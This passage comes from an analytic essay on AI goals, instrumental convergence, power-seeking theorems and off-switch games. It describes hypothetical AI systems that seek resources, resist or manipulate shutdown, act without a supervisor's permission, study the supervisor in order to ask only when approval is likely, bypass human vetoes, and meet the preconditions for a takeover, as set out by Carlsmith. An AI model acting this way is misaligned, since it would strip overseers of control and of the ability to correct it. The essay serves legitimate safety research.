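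The second premise, that capable systems will avoid exploitation, rests on the idea that developers and competition will remove anything that makes an AI less competent. Bales points out that successful organisations don't always remove such flaws. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences go in a circle, even though each member's are consistent. Many companies use majority voting anyway, presumably because few people exploit the flaw or because voting has other benefits.

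Bales also builds on Bostrom's point that inconsistencies do an agent little harm if nobody is likely to exploit them. A person determined to take advantage of an AI could just deceive it, and obeying the axioms would not protect it from that. Developers might do better to work on something else, such as improving the AI's understanding of financial markets.

These objections still leave some pressure towards consistency. Bales accepts that it may bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion is plausible but much weaker than the premise. Yudkowsky's own statement of the argument, which Ngo quotes, is also more careful than the simple version. He expects strong optimisation to remove the violations that are easy enough for humans to predict.

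The third premise faces the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. Shah raised this objection to Yudkowsky's argument, and Ngo largely agrees with him. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if its preferences are about cities, but not if it has preferences about whole histories and likes round trips. No theorem establishes which kind of preference an agent must have.

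Limiting preferences to states of the world doesn't settle the matter because, as Ngo observes, the traveller never returns to quite the same state. It is now older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. We ignore such details because they don't matter to us, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them enormously. The axioms also concern preferences at a single time, so they don't require an agent to keep the same utility function from one day to the next. Ngo accepts that a very capable agent would probably preserve its utility function, because it could do so much with it. He later added that he was no longer sure his definitions of coherence were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

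Bales concludes that the argument needs independent limits on which utilities and probabilities an AI is likely to have. Those limits might come from studying how developers train systems today, or from a general reason to expect simple utility functions. For example, a developer who scores a delivery agent on the number of parcels it has delivered by evening will tend to train away pointless circular journeys. But this depends on what the developer rewards, and a developer who also penalises lies is not training the agent only to maximise deliveries.

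Shah makes a similar distinction in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. He thinks superintelligent systems quite likely would pursue goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient, but he denies that coherence arguments show they must. A system could choose its actions because someone programmed it to, without having any goal. Even if all three of Bales's premises were true, the honest courier would have no reason to start lying, because none of the four axioms forbids it to prefer delivering six parcels without lying over delivering ten with one lie.

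### When a goal predicts something

The best reply to the charge of emptiness is that some utility functions are much more useful than others. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees with Shah that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that if modelling something as an expected-utility maximiser is a *good idea* for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you.

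Suppose you have watched a courier choose between left and right 20 times. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the courier did has to list all 20 choices, and it doesn't help predict the next one, because one such function fits the record followed by a left turn and another fits it followed by a right. By contrast, "it wants to arrive as soon as possible" is a short description. If it matches all 20 choices, the match is unlikely to be luck, since a courier that tossed a coin each time would match it in only about one in a million sets of 20 choices. It also predicts the next choice, even if roadworks have just made the usual road slower than the other.

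This reply gives the conditional claim some content without restricting goals to outcomes. The goal "Deliver as many parcels as possible without lying" covers the whole day, not just how it ends. Yet it is short, and we can use it to predict what the courier will do at a reception desk it has never visited. It makes little difference whether we call honesty part of the goal or a constraint on pursuing it, as long as we include it in the prediction, because a prediction based only on the parcels will be wrong about an honest courier.

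Simplicity doesn't always favour one description, though. "It never lies" and "it loses 11 points for each lie" are both short, and both fit a courier's behaviour on every ordinary day. They predict different behaviour only when 40 parcels depend on a lie. Arguments about AI risk also tend to concern unusually high stakes, so a record of good behaviour at low stakes doesn't show what the AI would do in the case that matters most.

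Shah is wary of redescribing rules as goals for a different reason. He imagines an AI that interprets ordinary-language instructions with common sense, so that it wouldn't stop people from giving it new ones. One could describe it as optimising for following human orders without doing anything that humans would reliably judge to be crazy. But he thinks people who describe it that way are tempted to conclude that getting the goal slightly wrong would be disastrous. That would probably be true of a machine that can maximise any function its builders program into it. He hopes that other systems could have the restraint built into how they reason, though he doesn't claim to know how to build one.

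### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Another way to give content to claims about a system's goals is to experiment on the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

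Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends three times in four and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that it usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that heads right in every case isn't choosing that direction in order to get cheese.

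The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. A thermostat can't find out that someone has rewired its heater to cool the room, so it would carry on as before and isn't an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't adapt. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the model may still act differently if someone tells it in its instructions that an action has a new effect.

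The test also distinguishes between the couriers. The first agent would stop lying if lies stopped working on receptionists. The agent that loses 11 points for each lie would start lying if a lie delivered enough parcels. The agent with the rule changes its route when a bridge closes, so it is aiming at deliveries. But it refuses to lie whatever a lie would achieve. Because that refusal isn't aimed at any result, a strict side constraint is not a goal by this test.

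The answer may change again if we include the agent's designers. They may have given the courier the rule only because customers trust honest couriers. The rule would then serve the designers' goal, even though the courier followed it regardless of the effects.

### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. MacDermott and colleagues define behaviour as directed at a goal to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming the system is optimising for that goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random gets the minimum. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise this definition in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They conclude that no such score can be objective, and that it only shows how well a particular formal model fits the system.

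Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve an agent that can't affect whether it succeeds. In a maze with no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one walking at random. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system never counts as directed at something it can't affect. A more practical remedy is to test the system where its choices make a difference. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent is able to do, then checks how fully it uses that ability on a task. This helps distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that can't find it.

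Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or just to have it. Each description adds a condition to the goal, and in a simple maze they all predict the same movements. "Deliver parcels" and "deliver parcels without lying" are related in the same way. An experimenter can tell them apart by creating a situation in which lying would help, but only after thinking of honesty as a possible condition, and there are always other conditions that nobody has thought to test.

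Looking inside the system doesn't remove this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect whether the models were pursuing goals. Such a classifier still has to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of the same goal.

In another of their examples, two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese but doesn't know its own position, and they choose their moves at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on how the other chooses. Even if the second mouse could watch the first one move, it would still need to know how the first mouse decides. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell.

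The standard measure applies only to a single agent whose success doesn't depend on anyone else's decisions, so it can't be used here. Game theory has methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and that the methods add their own assumptions about what the mice know. This shows that measurement can be impractical, not that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. But an observer can't work out what the first mouse wants from its movements alone, because if the mouse expects its rival to follow, setting off in the wrong direction may be its best way to get the cheese.

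## Why agents with different goals may choose the same strategy

An agent's strategy can depend on its goal even if many goals lead to the same strategy, just as the length of a month depends on which month it is even though seven months have 31 days. For example, the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will both gather resources.

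### Different numbers, same behaviour

Suppose one delivery agent's utility is the number of parcels it delivers, and another's is three times that number plus five. The second agent's expected utility for any option is three times the first's plus five, so both agents rank any set of options in the same order. We would naturally say that they have the same goal in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

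Reinforcement learning provides a less obvious case. A robot that earns points only when it reaches its customer may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress. Suppose the customer is five streets away and the developer gives the robot one point for each street it moves closer. The robot can earn points forever by walking one street forward and one street back. If the developer also takes away a point for each street the robot moves further away, walking back and forth earns nothing. Every route that reaches the customer then earns a bonus of five points, however many detours it includes, so the bonus doesn't affect which of those routes is best.

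Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general result in 1999. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and for each move from *s* to *s*′ add this to the reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. Over an endless series of moves, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state. Since that is the same for every policy, the added terms don't change which policies are best. Someone watching the trained robot can't tell whether it earned points only for arriving or also for getting closer.

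In these cases, the agents behave identically in every situation. Instrumental convergence concerns agents that behave the same way only some of the time. For example, a courier that wants to deliver parcels and a courier that wants to photograph the river may both drive to the bridge, but their strategies differ because they'll do different things when they get there.

### One outcome against two

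Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads only to outcome A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose B or C. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat all six rankings of A, B and C as equally likely. The agent goes left only if A is its favourite, which is true in two of the six rankings. Two thirds of such agents therefore go right, although none of them values having a choice for its own sake.

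In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a longer version in which an agent is offered a different prize each day. The agent can either wait or take the prize and end the game. If there are 100 prizes and the agent ranks them at random, it has a one in 100 chance of taking the first.

The result that most agents go right at the fork depends on some easily missed assumptions. If B and C are coffee in a blue cup and coffee in a white cup, most agents will value them almost equally, and the split will be close to half and half. The result also assumes that going right doesn't itself reduce an agent's utility. Suppose each outcome's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and going right subtracts 0.2. About 53 per cent of agents will then go left.

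### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) explains their model and criticises the conclusions people draw from it. The model is a Markov decision process, like Russell's for the coffee robot, with a finite number of states and less weight on later rewards. In one example, the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room, or shut down forever. The right-hand room has two further states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of its states, although it can leave and come back.

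Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state *s* as

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from *s* onwards, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well an agent can expect to do from a state when we don't know what it wants. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single reward. Entering the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. The left-hand room comes somewhere between.

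The theorem applies to any probability distribution over reward functions, and it considers every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If the futures available from one state include a copy of all the futures available from another, once we relabel the states, then at least as many shuffles give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A companion theorem compares choices. In the example, going right tends to be optimal more often than going left, and going left more often than shutting down.

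These results assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, that its rewards are assigned to states, and that shutdown is a single state that it cannot leave. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this conjecture. An agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. The theorems also allow for an agent that shuts itself down because it prefers that state to all others.

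Thorstad also objects to counting shuffles. Someone might help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four acts make helping her a bad choice, but we don't conclude that a person with ordinary morals is likely to harm her. A defender can reply that we know a lot about what such people value, whereas the theorem is meant for agents whose values we don't know. That is fair, but it makes the theorem's relevance depend on how much control developers have over what their systems value, which the theorem doesn't address.

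Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to make most agents harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but says it abandons the attempt to predict behaviour just by counting states.

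The second answer is more convincing. A coffee robot gets no coffee in Dreamland however many sheep it counts, so all of Dreamland is one bad outcome to it, just as most coffee drinkers see coffee in a blue cup and coffee in a white cup as the same outcome. To count the options in a room, we need to know which differences agents are likely to care about.

### Resources and what they cost

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that allocates resources among regions of the universe. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the state of each region, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Extra resources never remove an option, so in this model they can't harm the agent.

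A region that the agent doesn't care about can still supply resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a *cheap lunch* if it gives back all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. They prove that an agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch from a region it is indifferent to, as long as this doesn't use resources that its plans need elsewhere. If the proceeds would let it do better in other regions, every optimal strategy extracts something from this one. The same is true even if the agent cares about the region, when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. If the difference between the best and worst states of the human region is worth 10 to an agent, and it can gain 11 elsewhere by stripping that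 region, every optimal strategy takes resources from it.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also notes that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have an answer. In their example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. If it cares a lot about the human region, it will fill much of it with 1s, which is unlikely to be what the humans want. This is a serious worry, but it comes from the claim that human preferences are complicated and unlike the agent's, which, as Thorstad says, the theorems don't establish.

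The definition of a cheap lunch also leaves out most of the drawbacks of acquiring resources. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire an extreme amount is harder than trying for a moderate one, and it can go wrong in worse ways.

Sharadin's main argument is that an action helps a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Almost any goal is more likely to succeed if the agent acquires extreme resources rather than none, but this is alarming only if those are the only choices, and an agent can usually get a moderate amount. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be alarming, but many goals don't provide one. For example, having a million dollars instead of one doesn't make you more likely to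 succeed in buying a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, and it makes it harder to be middle class.

A modest goal might still lead to an extreme strategy, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The gum example avoids this partly because the buyer wants the gum right now, and making a fortune first would delay getting it. Sharadin grants, for the sake of argument, that more resources might always help with goals that have no natural end, such as calculating digits of pi. But he says Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals.

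Perhaps a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow is suspicious of this reply because a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about effort or distaste, but less clearly right about the risk of failure, because greater ability could reduce that risk regardless of what the agent wants.

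### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies her. The numbers all have the same average, are as likely to be above it as below it, and are independent of one another. Sia's choice is part of how the world turns out, so she can care about how she gets something as well as what she gets.

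In any single decision between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one of the acts is to gather resources. With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with several possible results has an expected utility that averages several random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. An act with a certain result is more likely to be the best on the list, and also more likely to be the worst. If the numbers come from the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

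√(Σ *p*²),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results, and 0.5 for an even chance of four. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them to desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she prefers of "*a* with my old desires" and "*b* with my old desires". If she changes them, she gets "*a* with new desires". This has the same structure as the fork, so she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, though it may not when other agents can observe her desires and respond to them.

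The prize game illustrates Gallow's last bias, towards acts that allow more choices later. This bias can lead Sia to risk death, as another of his games shows. She can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more of her possible plans start with playing than with the safe option, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play.

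Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Self-improvement might even leave more to chance, since an AI can't be sure what it will choose once it is more intelligent. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

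### What can be proved about power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that survival is a convergent goal. He argues that a living agent can choose to do nothing, so it can bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, along with much else. This treats being dead and being idle as the same outcome, which suits the coffee robot because its utility depends only on whether the coffee arrives. Gallow lets Sia prefer one to the other, so survival has no automatic advantage. His approach suits an agent that might care about anything, including its own existence.

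Tarsney makes few assumptions about goals in his proofs. He assumes that the probability distribution over utility functions treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives no weight to agents that are indifferent to everything. He describes each option by the set of *lotteries* it makes available. Each lottery gives the probabilities of the final outcomes under one strategy the agent could follow after choosing that option. If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the option with the larger set, because that option always lets the agent shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The agent would even accept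 a small risk of a bad outcome to get that option.

Real choices are rarely this simple, since most actions rule out something that another would allow. Tarsney therefore also compares options by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but under this comparison most agents may not choose the option with more lotteries. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. Going down gives the agent a choice of two lotteries over X, Y and Z, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels X and Y, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two from going down, so going down offers that lottery and one more. But agents go up if they prefer X to Y and down if they prefer Y to X, and random agents are equally likely to have either preference. Tarsney recovers a majority for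 the larger set by requiring it to extend beyond the relabelled smaller set in every direction.

He also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent veto one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

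| The agent's utilities | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is terrible (0), the other nine are fine (1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is wonderful (1), the other nine are worthless (0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Ranking the two options by "power" therefore can't predict which one most agents would choose. For that, we would need to know which kind of agent is more common.

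This matters less if an agent can get close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects without it are very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He expects it to predict much less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like total control.

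One agent can have power in this sense without anyone else having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

All of these results describe an observer's uncertainty. The agent at the fork knows what it wants, and the two-thirds chance that it will go right applies only if the observer knows nothing about its goals. An observer who knows how developers trained the agent should base her prediction on that instead. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that training made A its favourite, she should expect it to go left. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and Gallow thinks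 the way to find out is to study what kinds of desires such systems are likely to have.

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still expect it to take an option that adds to what it could otherwise do without giving anything up, and to seize near-total control if it can do so easily and safely. Where each option closes off something different, or where power is hard to get, she needs to know more about the goal to predict the agent's choice. However, even a modest probability of power-seeking may be enough to act on. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of it in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

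Behaviour that suits many goals also reveals little about which one an agent has. In the game with 100 prizes, an agent that takes the first prize reveals its favourite, while an agent that waits rules out only that prize and leaves 99 possibilities. An AI that gathers money and computing power might want to cure a disease or make paperclips, and an observer may not find out which until the AI starts to use them.

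## How a goal gives an agent reasons to predict other agents

An AI may have good reason to predict the people who are trying to predict it. When an agent's goal requires an outcome that another agent can affect, the first agent will better achieve its goal if it knows how the other would respond to each action it might take. The coffee robot, for example, has reason to predict the responses of anyone who might unplug it.

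In the expected-utility formula, other agents' responses come in through the probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*r* | *a*) × U(*a*, *r*)

Here *r* is a response the other agent might make to action *a*, and U(*a*, *r*) is the utility of the result. The goal still supplies only U. To fill in the probabilities, the agent has to know that the other agent exists and have some model of what it will do. It also has to believe that its own action affects the response. Without that belief, P(*r* | *a*) is the same for every action, and the agent treats the response as something it can prepare for but not influence.

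Predicting another agent doesn't always help. For example, if an owner does better by checking on her robot no matter what it does, she gains nothing from predicting what it will do.

### Asking permission

A robot values only completed tasks, each worth 1. It can ask its supervisor for permission to do a task, and she says yes half the time. A refusal is final. If the robot goes ahead without asking, she catches and stops it three times in ten. Asking has an expected value of 0.5 and going ahead has an expected value of 0.7, so the robot goes ahead.

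Suppose the robot also has a second task, which needs no permission but which it will lose if the supervisor catches it working on the first without asking. If it asks, it is certain to complete the second task and has a 50% chance of completing the first, for an average of 1.5 tasks. If it goes ahead without asking, it has a 70% chance of completing both and otherwise completes neither, for an average of 1.4. The robot therefore asks, even though its goal is the same as before and it hasn't come to respect its supervisor.

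The robot becomes more careful when it has more to lose. If *n* later tasks depend on staying out of trouble, it asks whenever the chance that she catches it is above 0.5/(*n* + 1). That threshold is one half with no later tasks, one quarter with one, and one twentieth with nine.

The table keeps the goal and the two tasks fixed and changes only what the robot believes.

| What the robot believes about the supervisor | Asking | Going ahead | Choice |
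|---|---|---|---|
| She catches three in ten of the robots that don't ask | 1.5 | 1.4 | Ask |
| She catches two in ten of the robots that don't ask | 1.5 | 1.6 | Go ahead |
| She shuts down three in ten robots before they finish anything, whether or not they ask | 1.05 | 1.4 | Go ahead |
| She doesn't exist | Not an option | 2 | Go ahead |

The robot in the third row expects trouble as often as the robot in the first. It goes ahead because it thinks asking won't help.

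The single strategy "ask when there is enough to lose" could produce the reversal between one task and two tasks, so the evidence against the strict claim comes from the first two rows.

In the same example, a robot that knew beforehand what the supervisor would answer could ask only when the answer was going to be yes, and complete both tasks. Otherwise it would go ahead without asking, and complete an average of 1.4 tasks if her answers are unrelated to how closely she watches. Its overall average would be 1.7 tasks, 0.2 more than if it asked without knowing the answer. The robot therefore has a reason to study its supervisor as long as doing so reduces its expected total by less than 0.2 tasks. Since this reason comes from the robot's own goal, a machine's close attention to a person's wishes is not evidence that it cares about her interests.

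### Friend, foe or weather

An agent can get evidence about whether its own behaviour changes what others do. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In each round, the machine hides a reward behind one lever, and the player wins by pulling that lever. For 1,000 rounds, the player either tosses a coin to choose each lever or follows a fixed rule that pulls each lever exactly 500 times. Both strategies divide the pulls about equally.

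Four machines each start with a 60% probability of putting the reward behind the second lever, but they respond differently to the player's strategy. Each machine multiplies its probability of putting the reward behind each lever by *e*^(β*u*), where *u* is the player's chance of pulling that lever, and rescales the results to add up to one. When β is zero, the player's strategy has no effect. A positive β makes the reward more likely to be behind the levers the player favours, and a negative β makes it less likely. This rule gives the following average success rates.

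| Machine | Coin tosses | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (β = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly (β = 1) | 50% | 72% |
| Hostile (β = −1) | 50% | 28% |
| Very hostile (β = −2) | 50% | 13% |

The player's goal is always to win, but the best strategy depends on the machine. Always pulling the second lever wins 60 per cent of the time against the indifferent machine and 80 per cent against the friendly one, but only 17 per cent against the very hostile one, where choosing by coin flip would win half the time. Being predictable helps the player when the other agent is friendly, but randomising is better when it is hostile.

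To find out which kind of machine it faces, a player can start with a probability for each value of β and revise those probabilities after each round. It can also check whether the machine's placements depend on the player's strategy even after accounting for the lever the player pulled, since only a reactive machine has access to that strategy. A player that always tosses a coin protects itself from foes but never discovers its friends, because the four machines look identical to it. Ortega and Legg also point out that learning an attitude from past rounds requires further assumptions, such as that the attitude doesn't change. That assumption could fail if, for example, a person helped a robot for years and then stopped.

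"Friendly" and "hostile" here describe how an agent affects the player's winnings, not the agent's motives. A supervisor who stops a robot counts as hostile to a robot that only wants to complete tasks, but as friendly to one that wants whatever she wants, because she stops it when it is about to make a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models a robot of the second kind. The robot's goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know U, the amount a certain action is worth to her. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

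A robot that treats the person's decision as random has no reason to wait for it. If she lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of U, then waiting is worth *p* times the average value of U. That is never more than the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or switching off. Russell's coffee robot faced a human who interfered at random in this way.

If the person instead allows the action exactly when it is good for her, waiting gives the robot the good results without the bad ones. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from one of Russell's books. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking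 is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids a 40 per cent chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

If Rob is more confident and thinks the value could be anywhere between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so deferring is still slightly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and that it does strictly better if it assigns some probability to the action being good for that person and some to it being bad.

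The value of asking Alice depends on how reliably she judges. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 18 − 26*e* to the less confident Rob and 40.5 − 41*e* to the more confident one. The first Rob should ask unless she errs more than about 31 per cent of the time, while the second should stop asking once she errs more than 1.2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will err is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch.

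People tend to make more mistakes when little is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person approve an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−U/*b*)),

where *b* measures how noisy her judgement is. If *b* is 10, she wrongly approves an action that costs her 20 about 12 per cent of the time, and one that costs her 2 about 45 per cent of the time. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring is

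σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's approval rises steeply with the value of the action. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own, so the second term is the loss her interventions would cause if she made them at random. If her decisions don't depend on U, π′ is zero and only the second term remains.

The robot's goal is always to do what is good for the person, but whether it defers to her depends on its beliefs about her preferences and judgement. Designers can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn her preferences some other way would have less reason to defer.

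Neth adds that the result depends on the robot's decision rule. Deferring benefits the robot because learning does, but learning always benefits only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, since evidence can mislead. Revising beliefs exactly is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow for its own mistakes, and it can then sometimes be rational for it to turn down free information. How often this would happen in practice is unclear, and Neth claims only that deference isn't guaranteed.

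Even a person who never errs may know less than the AI. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI helping someone delete files. Her computer runs an old or a new operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of them, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Working code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

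If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes when she has the new system and no when she has the old one, for an average payoff of 1. But she then vetoes the old code on the old system, where it would work, and approves it on the new system, where it fails. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, even though the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing the AI does.

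The person would choose this arrangement, so in the model it does her no harm. But people want off switches partly in case an AI's goal or beliefs are wrong, and the model assumes that the AI's goal is right. If the AI could tell her everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision. Partial steps are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

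### When seeking power would be rational

An AI whose goal is not the person's good needs a different analysis. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, or get them to press it, even when they must give up something they value to do so. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) asks more broadly when an AI's whole situation would make seeking power rational. He focuses on an AI that tries to take over the world, but says the same factors apply to milder cases, such as interfering with shutdown.

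Carlsmith starts with the prerequisites for an AI to attempt a takeover. Some concern its abilities, its beliefs and how it decides. It must be able to make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour in this case must come from that planning. Its search must include plans for taking over, and it must carry out the plan it chooses. Two more prerequisites concern its goals. It must want some outcome in the world, and it must care about a long enough period for the power to be useful. For example, an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

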